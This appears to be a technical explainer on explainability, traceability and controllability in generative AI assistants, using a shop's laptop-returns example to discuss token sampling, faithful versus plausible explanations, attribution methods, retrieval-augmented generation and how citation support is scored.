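# Explainability, traceability and controllability in generative AI assistants

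## What explainability, traceability and controllability mean for an assistant

A generative AI assistant is software that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The company that runs the assistant adds instructions, a search function, other tools and an interface. Examples include ChatGPT and the chat window on a shop's website that answers questions about deliveries and refunds.

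Explainability is how well people can learn why an assistant gave a particular output. Traceability is how well they can link an output to the sources, data, model version and steps that produced it. Controllability is how reliably a deliberate change to the assistant changes its behaviour as intended, without unwanted effects.

Because of the way a language model writes, a citation under an answer may not show why the assistant gave that answer, where the answer came from or which page to edit if it is wrong, even though it appears to show all three.

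### How an assistant produces an answer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a laptop. The assistant's search finds three texts. The current returns policy gives 30 days. An old policy, still online, gives 14. In a forum post, another customer remembers getting 30 days. The assistant answers "You can return a laptop within 30 days" and adds a link to the current policy.

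The model builds that sentence out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the words "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer of *n* tokens, given a prompt *q*, is therefore a product:

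$$P(\text{answer}\mid q)=P(a_1\mid q)\times P(a_2\mid q,a_1)\times\cdots\times P(a_n\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

Here $a_1$ is the first token of the answer, $a_2$ the second, and so on. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens already written, so every token the model outputs becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

The software usually picks each token partly by chance. Suppose an answer so far reads "You can return a laptop within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.85 and "14" a probability of 0.12. If the software draws at random from those probabilities, about one customer in eight gets the wrong limit, even though the documents, instructions and model are the same for everybody. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes two settings that affect the draw. Temperature rescales the probabilities, and at a temperature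 of 0.5 the share of customers who get "14" falls to about one in fifty. Top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold *p*, so with *p* at 0.8 only "30" would remain. A customer who gets "14" gets it partly by chance, so many attribution methods explain how probable a statement was rather than why it appeared in a particular answer.

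The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they hold in-weights knowledge, which is whatever the model learned in training and can state without being given a document. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn facts, such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, simply from practice at predicting the next word. It can also learn this way that shops often allow 30 days for returns, and then give that figure for a shop it has no information about.

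The context is all the text the model receives when it answers. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that the software silently places before the user's words. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting changes the context but not the weights. A correction typed into one conversation therefore has no effect on the next unless the product stores it and adds it to the new context.

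Search results also reach the model as context. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes an orchestration program that runs the web search and then rewrites the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to answer from the content that follows. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Output from other tools, such as a code interpreter or an order database, can enter the context in the same way. For the laptop question, the model receives the system prompt, the question, both policies and the forum post as one long run of tokens, in which only the wording and the markers around each passage distinguish a rule from a recollection.

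*ContextCite* (2024), a paper on measuring which parts of a context influence an answer, says that methods for finding supporting sources typically train or prompt a model to produce citations along with its statements. Such a citation is also generated text. The customer would see the same sentence and the same link whether "30 days" came from the current policy, the forum post, the weights, a line in the system prompt, or several of these together.

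### The definitions in use

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, adopts a definition of explainable AI in which, given an audience, the system "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The audience matters in the laptop question because a customer may be satisfied to learn that a 30-day rule replaced a 14-day rule, while an engineer at the shop wants to know whether the policy's date, its place in the search results, or an instruction determined the answer. The definition doesn't rule out reasons that make a system's functioning seem clear but that the output didn't depend on. Herrera treats that problem separately, as one of faithfulness.

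Schneider's survey covers methods that help people understand a single output or a whole model. The explanations it describes might include "lineage", which is a record of who supplied the data or the model and which data led to a decision. In this usage, traceability is part of explainability.

Software standards define traceability separately. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for software life-cycle processes, calls it the "degree to which a relationship can be established among two or more logical entities" (as quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang, 2026). Typical entities are a requirement and the check that verifies it. The definition covers only links, and a sound link can still lead to an unreliable source. Azarang, who studies how companies release AI systems, therefore distinguishes traceability from justifiability, which asks whether the evidence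 available at the time justified a step. A log that ties "30 days" to the forum post makes the answer traceable, but even a better log can't settle whether a shop should base its promises on a stranger's memory.

A link to the policy page is also a weak trace by itself. If the shop edits the page next week, the link will lead to text that the model never received. According to Azarang, an AI system's behaviour depends on its source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. Any of the others can change while the code stays the same. To trace the laptop answer fully, the shop would need to have logged the policy as it stood at the time, the other passages that the search returned, the model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

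*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, defines controllability as whether interventions achieve their intended effects. It distinguishes this from human control, which concerns whether authorised people can inspect, redirect, interrupt and correct a system. The distinction is useful because a shop can have every permission and settings page for its assistant and still find that a new instruction makes no difference.

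Suppose the shop shortens the limit to 21 days and replaces the policy page. To test control, it would ask the question in many different wordings before and after the update, and count how often the answer changes to 21 days. It would also ask about phone returns and warranties, because those answers should stay the same. Some answers about the limit may still be wrong, because the search can still find the old policy and the forum post, and the weights favour the same figure as before.

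*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) discusses a wider idea of control, "meaningful human control", which took shape in debates over autonomous weapons and who bears responsibility for what they do. The paper treats it as a unity of human understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, and acknowledges that it has no universally accepted definition. By that measure, a shop that can steer its assistant without understanding it has only part of what it needs. Requiring all three seems right for weapons or surgical robots. The definition is less helpful for measurement, because it makes understanding and tracing parts of control, so nobody can use it to find out whether an assistant has one without the others.

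An assistant can easily have one of these properties without the others. If the shop logs everything in Azarang's list, its staff can reconstruct exactly which texts the model received but still not know which of them raised the probability of "30". Pu and colleagues similarly write that observable traces may reveal a violation without identifying the computation behind it.

Suppose the shop now deletes its logs and adds a line to the system prompt saying that the return period for laptops is 30 days. If every later test gives 30 days, the shop controls this answer. But it has not learned how the model would otherwise have weighed the two policies, and if a customer complains in March about an answer from January, it cannot show which version of the prompt was in use at the time.

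Engineers can also explain an error without being able to correct it. Suppose they put a false policy of 45 days into the context, remove the other texts, and find that the assistant still answers 30. This is good evidence that the figure comes from the weights. But if the shop rents the model from another company and cannot retrain it, and an instruction to follow the supplied policy has already failed, the engineers have no way to fix the error. An explanation can also lack traceability. Engineers might establish from a saved context that a passage reading "14 days" caused a wrong answer, but be unable to trace the passage because nobody recorded which file it came from.

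A test of one property is therefore weak evidence for another. Pu and colleagues call for separate tests, with explanations tested for faithfulness and control tested by the effects of interventions.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The customer might ask the assistant why the limit is 30 days. The assistant would likely reply that it relied on the current policy because that policy replaced an older one. This reply sounds sensible. It is a self-explanation, a reason the model generates for its own answer.

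An explanation is plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at the output. Schneider and Herrera both make roughly this distinction, and Herrera adds truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts or with the source text. The assistant's reply is plausible, and it is truthful because the 30-day policy did replace the 14-day one. It is faithful only if that replacement played a part in producing the answer. To test this, the engineers could swap the dates on the two policies, change nothing else and ask again. If the answer changes to 14 days, the result supports the explanation. If it stays at 30, the dates did not determine the answer.

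An explanation can also be faithful but useless. A complete list of the arithmetic behind the token "30" would be completely faithful, but it would not help a customer or most engineers. Schneider accepts that explanations of generative models need to be more abstract for people to understand them in a reasonable time. Every readable explanation therefore leaves something out, so the remaining check is whether the factors it names affected the output.

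Plausibility and faithfulness also require different evidence. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people what they think of an explanation. User surveys can't measure faithfulness, because a model can write fluent reasons for an answer whether or not those reasons influenced it. To test faithfulness, researchers have to examine or interfere with the model.

### Sources that support a statement and sources that caused it

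Citations raise a similar problem. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that researchers were using "attribution" for two different things. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to produce it.

Their framework defines both kinds of attribution in the same form. A function *v*(*z*, *s*) scores how well a possible source *s* qualifies for a piece of the output *z*, and the attributions are all the pairs whose score reaches a chosen cut-off. For corroborative attribution, *v* measures whether *s* implies *z*, which anyone who has both texts can check. For contributive attribution, *v* measures whether the output depended on *s*, so checking it requires some access to the model. Worledge and colleagues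 mainly had training data in mind as the cause, while *ContextCite* applies contributive attribution to the context, usually sentence by sentence.

In the laptop case, the current policy and the forum post both support "30 days", and either, both or neither may have caused the assistant to write it. A source can also prompt wording that it does not support. If the assistant writes that the limit is "now" 30 days, the old policy may well have prompted the "now", although it gives a different number.

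The kind of attribution needed depends on who is asking. A customer who wants to hold the shop to 30 days needs a document that supports the claim, and the current policy is enough even if the model never relied on it. The shop's engineers need to know what caused the model to give that figure, because if it came from the forum post, editing the cited page may not change the answer. Worledge and colleagues argue more generally that checking facts against an outside source does little to explain why a model produced them or to help correct the model when they are wrong.

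The same distinction applies to citations. Citation support means that the cited source backs the claim. Citation faithfulness also requires that the source influenced the model in making the claim. A citation with support but no influence is post-rationalised. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this risk for RAG systems, where a model may answer from memory and then add a correct citation that played no part in producing the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) traced between 1.2% and 15.7% of checkable claims to memory in six fairly small open models. All but the two smallest models nearly always cited a passage for such claims anyway.

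Documents that an answer doesn't cite can also influence it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) separately measures answer correctness, the match between citations and the expected sources, and the influence of each document. In one worked example, the citations passed the audit, but one cited document had only weak influence on the output while seven uncited ones shifted it. The threshold for influence is normally the median score within the example, so about half of the documents will count as influential however small their effects are. The example shows that the measurements can diverge, but it is little evidence of how often or how far they do.

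### Why feature scores carry over poorly to generated text

Explaining the output of older kinds of AI often meant giving each input a score. For example, a model that assesses loan applications takes a few inputs, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, and returns one number. A feature attribution method scores how much each input raised or lowered that number. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, do this by altering the inputs and measuring how the prediction changes.

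SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Naudot and colleagues set it out for language models. With *X* as the set of features and *v*(*S*) as the payoff when only the features in the subset *S* are present, the score of feature $x_i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{x_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{x_i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

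A feature's Shapley value is the weighted average of how much the payoff changes when the feature is added to each possible combination of the others. It gives credit to redundant features, which simpler methods miss. Suppose the current policy and the forum post are the only relevant texts, and either is enough to make the assistant answer "30". Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so a removal test scores both at zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them one half.

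The first problem is the payoff *v*, which has to be a number. A loan model returns one, but an assistant returns a paragraph. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives this as the reason LIME and SHAP are harder to extend to generative models, whose output is a sequence rather than a label. Schneider describes a classifier's label as one decision and a generated text as many, about content, tone, order and wording. Someone has to convert the text into a number before applying the formula. In their experiments, Naudot and colleagues use each new output's similarity to the original as the payoff. This is workable, but a general similarity measure may score "within 30 days" and "within 14 days" as nearly identical, even though the number of days is the only difference the customer cares about.

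In the standard theory, the scores add up exactly to the difference between the payoff with all features present and the payoff with none. The proof requires *v*(*S*) to have the same value wherever it appears, but an assistant that samples its tokens at random can give different outputs for the same subset. Naudot and colleagues show that the guarantee then fails, and that storing and reusing the first output for each subset restores it, although the scores then describe one particular set of draws. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. This is largely compatible with *llmSHAP*, whose guarantees apply only once someone has reduced the text to a number.

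The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs to a loan model form 1,024 subsets, which a computer can evaluate in moments. Twenty retrieved passages form more than a million, and each subset needs a fresh answer from a large model. Naudot and colleagues test a shortcut that evaluates only a few neighbouring features at a time. This reduces the computation, but the scores no longer add up to the total, and two features that contribute equally may get different scores.

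The deepest problem arises because the model uses its own output as input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so a method that scores every preceding word will give them much of the credit. But someone who wants to know which part of the English sentence "noir" comes from is looking for "black".

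Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using a method called Integrated Gradients. On average, 29% of the attribution went to tokens the model had already written, 25% to the user's question, 10% to the system prompt, and the rest to formatting markers. When Nguyen held the model's own tokens fixed and let only the prompt receive scores, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. The answers were at most 16 tokens long. In an answer of several paragraphs, the model's own words make up far more of the input, and their share of the attribution may well be larger.

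Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as a verdict on the prompt. The scores are still informative. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the ranking did better than random orderings for 91% of the tokens under study. But the scores measure something narrower than the reader may assume, so Nguyen recommends stating the attribution question in full, including which output is under study, what stays fixed and which inputs may receive credit. For the laptop, the engineers could ask how much each of the three texts changes the probability of the token "30", with the words before it held fixed.

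## How retrieval and cited sources work

Before a shop's AI assistant can write "You can return a laptop within 30 days", the shop's software has to pick a few short texts out of what may be thousands of pages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) gave this approach its name. It describes a system that joined a pretrained language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The system set records on three question-answering benchmarks and wrote more specific and factual text than a comparable model without the index. According to *Retro-li* (2024), the index held 100-word passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and training adjusted the search and the text generation together. A shop today would normally add a search function without changing the model, so that it can replace the returns policy without retraining anything.

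### From a web page to the model's context

The software first cuts every document into passages, often called chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with each chunk repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. A 2,000-token returns page therefore becomes four chunks, and most of its sentences appear in two of them.

Cutting text by length can separate a rule from the words that limit it. If the shop's old policy begins with "valid until 31 March" and the 14-day rule for laptops comes 900 tokens later, no chunk with the rule will contain the date. *RAGVA* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach at Transurban, an Australian toll-road company that built a customer-service assistant. Its engineers cut help pages by section and added tags for topic, type and keywords. The shop could add a date tag in the same way.

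The software then builds an index, so that it doesn't have to reread every chunk for each question. For keyword search, the index lists the chunks in which each word occurs. A common way to rank them is BM25, a formula that came out of work at City University in London, and Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the theory behind it. The score of a chunk *d* for a question *q* is

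$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}w_t\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{t,d}}{f_{t,d}+k_1B_d},\qquad B_d=1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{\bar{L}}$$

$$w_t=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

Here $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the chunk, $L_d$ is the chunk's length, and $\bar{L}$ is the average chunk length. *N* is the number of chunks in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The weight $w_t$, called the inverse document frequency (IDF), is higher for rarer words. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and *b* controls the penalty for long chunks. *BM25 Reference*, a page of study notes, gives typical values of 1.2 to 2.0 for $k_1$ and 0.75 for *b*.

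Suppose the shop has 10,000 chunks, of which 200 contain "laptop" and 1,500 contain "return". With natural logarithms, "laptop" has an IDF of 3.89 and "return" 1.73. If $k_1$ is 1.2, a chunk of average length scores 5.62 on these two words if it contains each once, and 3.41 if it contains "return" ten times but not "laptop".

BM25 fails when the policy says "notebook computers may be sent back" and the customer asks about returning a laptop. Embedding search deals with this by turning the question and each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

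$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI compares cosine similarity with a simple measure of shared words, using the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% for shared words and 65% for cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% for shared words and 28% for cosine similarity.

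Neither formula measures whether a passage is true or current. If the shop's two policies differ only in a date and a number, both methods will give them almost the same score.

Many systems combine keyword and embedding search and add a reranker, typically a slower model that compares the question with each of the top results. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the question, splits it into several queries if necessary, runs both searches on each, reranks the results and by default adds up to 20 chunks to the context. At 800 tokens each, that is up to 16,000 tokens of source text. Rewriting the question can lose information. If "How long do I have to return the laptop I bought in March?" becomes "laptop return period", the query no longer includes the purchase month, which determines which policy applies.

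The software now assembles the context. In its guide to citation formatting, OpenAI recommends giving each piece of source material a stable ID and readable text, and optionally a title, web address and date. The current policy might have the ID "block1", the old policy "block2" and the forum post "block3". The model writes its sentence followed by a marker containing "block1", and ordinary code replaces the marker with a link. Because the model only copies a short ID, it can't garble the web address, but it can still write the wrong ID. OpenAI recommends citing blocks like these by default because citing a whole handbook is imprecise and citing exact line numbers is harder for the model.

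### Ways of producing a citation

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that a standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system needs an additional mechanism to produce citations. The mechanism developers choose determines what a reader can infer from a citation.

The simplest method is to let the model answer without any documents and then search for pages that agree. The model would write "30 days" from its weights, and the search would find the current policy. The citation shows the customer that a supporting page exists, which may be all they need, but not how the model produced the answer, because the page played no part in it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations unfaithful by design. The search may also find support for whatever the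 model writes, even if it is wrong. If the model had written "14 days", the same search might well have returned the old policy.

Other systems retrieve documents, have the model answer without citation markers, and then match sentences in the answer to sources. In the version Wallat and colleagues describe, the matching step runs its own search, so it can cite a page that was never in the model's context. If the software matches only against passages in the context, the reader at least knows that the model received the cited text.

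The matching step can also use evidence from the model. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace sources through hidden states, which are numbers the network computes while processing text, or through attention, the weights with which it combines information from earlier tokens. These methods need extra computation after the answer is finished. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), a model receives the finished answer and writes a program of steps that would rebuild it from the sources. The paper calls the result contributive attribution, but the program shows only one way the answer could have arisen. The paper also scores its citations by their overlap with reference annotations, which does not test what caused the original text.

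In the "block1" example, the model writes citations along with the answer. If the software rejects unknown IDs, the reader knows that the cited passage was in the context, but not whether it influenced the sentence. A marker normally follows the claim, so the model has already written "30 days" when it chooses an ID. Wallat and colleagues treat such markers as a form of self-explanation, which may be faithful but is not guaranteed to be.

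Developers can reverse this order by having the model copy relevant quotations first and then write the answer from them. Schreieder and colleagues mention a related prompting technique called chain-of-quote. Software can check a quotation against the source character by character, and a customer can see the exact words. Because the quotation is in the context before the answer begins, it can influence the answer, which a marker added later can't do. The model's weights may still have made 30 days the likely answer from the start, and this may have affected which passage the model copied.

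Finally, developers can train a model to cite, usually by adjusting its weights on examples of well-cited answers. Schreieder and colleagues found training of some kind in 45% of the papers. *C²-Cite* uses training to tie each citation marker more closely to the content it refers to, so that citation depends less on how well the model follows formatting instructions. OpenAI recommends particular markers because they closely match those in its models' training, and warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more errors. A trained model may cite more accurately, but what a reader can infer from its citations still depends on what the training rewarded. If it rewarded citing sources that support the answer, a model could score well by answering from its weights and then finding a source that matches.

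*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. All but one of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On ALCE, a set of open-domain questions, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards covered 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart for citing during writing covered 37%. On FEVER, a set of factual claims, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but 27% for coverage, while citing afterwards scored about 75% on both.

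The FEVER result is hard to interpret. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of citations given that are correct) and recall (the share of reference citations found). A score of 94% requires a recall of at least 88%, yet the paper defines coverage in almost the same way as recall. The effect of retrieval is clearer. For citing during writing, adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%, a larger difference than that between the two ways of citing.

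Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written as the first choice for high-stakes uses, partly because human annotators found full support for 78% of answers cited this way and 69% of those cited during writing. That advice is more useful to customers who want to check a claim than to engineers who need to correct one.

### Search agents

If the customer asks which of five shops has the longest return period for laptops, one search will probably not be enough. A search agent can search repeatedly. After each set of results, the model writes either another query or the answer. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. OpenAI's reasoning models can use its web search tool to search, open a page and look for text within it. With Google's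 search tool, the Gemini model decides whether a search would improve the answer and, if so, writes one or more queries.

Later queries depend on earlier results, so a page can affect the answer without supporting any sentence in it. Suppose a forum post mentions that one shop extends its limit at Christmas. The model searches for the extension, finds the official page and cites it. The forum post gets no citation, although the model might never have run that search without it.

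A list of search results can also include pages the model never read. In recent versions of Anthropic's tool, for example, the model can write code that filters the results before they enter its context. Developers can omit these intermediate results from the response, which makes it shorter but leaves them with less to examine if someone later disputes the answer.

### What current assistants return with a citation

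Companies such as the shop usually rent a model through a programming interface, and the fields in the interface's responses limit what their assistants can show. The main sources for these fields are the web search guides above, OpenAI's *File search* and Anthropic's *Citations*. The table gives their contents as of late 2026.

| Service | Contents of a citation | Other information available |
|---|---|---|
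| Web search, OpenAI | Web address, title and position in the answer | All web addresses consulted, on request |
| File search, OpenAI | File ID, file name and position in the answer | Retrieved passages, on request |
| Documents, Anthropic | Exact source text and its location | The developer supplied the documents |
| Web search, Anthropic | Web address, title and up to 150 characters of source text | Queries, page dates and encrypted page content |
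| Web search, Google | Web address, title and position in the answer | Queries |

Only Anthropic's citations include words from the source. The company's software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and converts the model's citations into the corresponding text and location. The quoted words should therefore match the document, but they may not support the claim. Developers can also attach a title and background notes to a document. The model receives these but can't cite them. If a shop marks a policy as "replaced in April" in the notes, that may determine which policy the model follows without appearing in a citation.

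Google's sample code for displaying citations can mislead because it prints "Cited text" before a sentence from the model's own answer, in this case about Spain winning Euro 2024. The code contains no passage from the news site it links to. A separate Google enterprise service returns a list of retrieved references and connects parts of the answer to them.

OpenAI says the position data in a web citation shows where in the response the sources "were used". In its formatting guide, however, the model writes a marker and software converts it, with no step that measures a source's influence on the answer. An uncited page may also have influenced the answer, so OpenAI's longer list of consulted addresses is useful.

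### Where the process fails

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) warns that errors in a RAG system can build up from one stage to the next and become difficult to trace. In the laptop example, the first possible failure is that the search misses the current policy. The policy may use different words from the customer, or its chunk may rank 21st when only 20 fit. The model then answers from the forum post, the old policy or its weights, and its wording may not show that the best source was missing.

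The search may also find an outdated passage. OpenAI's retrieval service lets developers restrict a search by date, but only if they have attached dates to the files. OpenAI also warns that a deleted file can still appear in results for a short period. Its web search has a mode that uses only stored pages, which may be older than the live versions.

The model can misread a passage even when the right one is in its context. Suppose the current return policy allows 30 days for unopened laptops and 14 for opened ones, and the assistant answers only "30 days". The link leads to the right page, and a customer who looks for "30" there will find it, but they would have to read the whole rule to notice the error.

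The marker may also point to the wrong passage. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises its nightlife. If the model already has the answer in its weights, it may cite the second document merely because it contains the word "Berlin". The shop's assistant could similarly cite a page about a 30-day free trial.

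The last failure happens when someone edits the cited page after the answer is complete. A saved quotation lets the customer see what has changed, so even Anthropic's short 150-character quotation is valuable here. With only a web address and a title, the customer can't tell whether the model misread the page or the shop rewrote it.

Engineers can find out which failure occurred by checking the stages in order: whether the index contained the current policy, whether the search returned it, whether it reached the context, and whether the answer and the marker agree with it. These checks require the retrieved passages, which OpenAI's file search leaves out of its response unless the developer asks for them.

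### Why the search returned a passage

If BM25 ranks the old policy above the new one, engineers can see why, because the score is a sum with one term for each word in the question. In the earlier calculation, "laptop" contributed 3.89 of the 5.62 points. An embedding score can't be divided this way because the numbers in the vectors don't correspond to particular words.

Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, explain embedding scores by ablation. They remove one word from the passage, compute a new vector and measure the cosine with the question again. The importance of word *i* depends on the drop

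$$\Delta_i=\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})-\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}_{-i})$$

where $\mathbf{d}_{-i}$ is the vector of the passage without that word. If the old policy scores 0.71, and 0.58 without "laptop" but 0.70 without "within", then "laptop" did far more to bring the passage up. The method needs no access to the inside of the embedding model, only the ability to run it again.

In a user study, participants marked the words they thought important for retrieval, and the explanations were 64.7% complete when compared with those words. This measures plausibility. The method itself is better evidence of faithfulness, because each drop is the measured effect of removing a word. Like other removal tests, it can miss redundant words, such as "laptop" in a text that uses it three times. Sudhi and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring single words overlooks how embedding models are trained.

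A list of important words explains why a passage scored well, but the engineers want to know why the old policy ranked above the new one. "Laptop" and "return" will probably be important in both, so they don't explain the order. The engineers could edit the old policy where it differs from the new one, rerun the whole search after each edit, including any query rewriting and reranking, and see which edit reverses the order.

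## Testing whether a cited source supports the claim

A customer can test whether a citation supports the claim "You can return a laptop within 30 days" by following the link and looking for the rule on the page. Researchers run the same test on thousands of answers, mostly with software. The test does not show whether the page influenced the answer, which requires a different kind of experiment.

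### From an answer to a list of verdicts

The first step is to split the answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that someone can check separately. "You can return a laptop within 30 days, and postage is free" contains two claims, and the cited page may support only one. Many tests check whole sentences instead, which is simpler but doesn't resolve cases where the source supports only part of a sentence. Splitting also introduces errors. *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers claim by claim, acknowledges that its human validation could not catch claims the splitting software had dropped.

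Next, the tester decides which statements need a source, since some, such as "I'm happy to help", do not. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) skipped this step in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* because almost every sentence in their models' answers carried information. Their benchmark, ALCE, scores citations automatically, and later work still uses its two main measures.

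The tester also has to match claims with citations, and conventions for this differ. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In the TREC 2024 RAG Track, an evaluation of 45 systems that retrieve documents and cite them, a sentence without its own citation automatically counted as unsupported. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, the first rule gives four cited claims and the second gives one.

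The software then fetches the cited text, and a judge decides whether it supports the claim. The judge may be a person, an LLM or an entailment model, a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The last step is to add up the verdicts.

### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The reader interprets *s* as of a particular time, because "the sale ended last week" means something different each week.

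The statement also has to make sense by itself. If a customer asks about laptops and the assistant replies "30 days", the rater has to expand the reply to "The shop accepts laptop returns within 30 days" before comparing it with the source. Rashkin and colleagues therefore used two stages. Raters first saw the conversation and the answer, without the source, and decided whether they could understand everything in the answer. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the answer. If they had seen the source from the start, they might have used it to fill gaps in an unclear answer.

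The test permits some inference. A source that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports a statement of his age when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. Raters must judge how much arithmetic or background knowledge to allow, and much of their disagreement comes from that judgment.

### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE replaces the ordinary reader with an entailment model, $\phi$. It outputs 1 if a text implies a statement and 0 otherwise. For an answer with *n* statements, let $C_i$ be the set of passages that statement $s_i$ cites. The statement's recall is

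$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C_i\neq\varnothing \text{ and } \phi(\text{all of } C_i \text{ together},\,s_i)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the answer's citation recall is the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$. It measures how much of the answer has full support.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. ALCE calls a citation $c_{i,j}$ irrelevant if it fails to support the statement alone and the other citations support it without its help:

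$$\phi(c_{i,j},s_i)=0\quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i\setminus\{c_{i,j}\},\,s_i)=1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Two sources that each support the whole statement both score 1, because people often cite more than one source for an important claim.

Here is an answer from the shop's assistant about a laptop called the Aero 14.

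| Statement | Cited pages and their content | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return it within 30 days. | Returns policy: 30 days for laptops | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Return postage is free. | Postage page: free for items over £500. Product page: the Aero 14 costs £650 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Refunds arrive within five days. | Delivery page: orders arrive within five days | 0 | 0 of 1 |
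| You need the original box. | None | 0 | None |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations score 1, so precision is 75%. Some papers, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine the two in a harmonic mean called citation F1, which is 60% here.

The third and fourth statements both score zero on recall, although the third links the customer to a page that does not support it and the fourth only lacks a link. The fourth statement is not counted in precision because it has no citation, so an assistant that cited only one sentence in fifty would have a precision of 100% if that citation were correct.

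The scores can also change abruptly. If the assistant had left out the product page, the postage statement would no longer be fully supported, and recall would fall to 1/4. Precision would fall to 1/3 because the postage page would also score 0, even though it is still the right page to cite. Neither measure accounts for importance, so a wrong refund period lowers the scores no more than a wrong opening hour.

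Another scoring rule gives different numbers for the same answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save money, they judged only the first citation in each sentence. If the postage page counts as partial support, the Aero answer earns 1.5 points. Dividing by its three judged citations gives a precision of 50%, and dividing by its four statements gives a recall of 37.5%.

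Gao and colleagues found that a system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result word for word and citing it. ALCE therefore measures fluency and correctness separately from citation quality.

### How well judges agree

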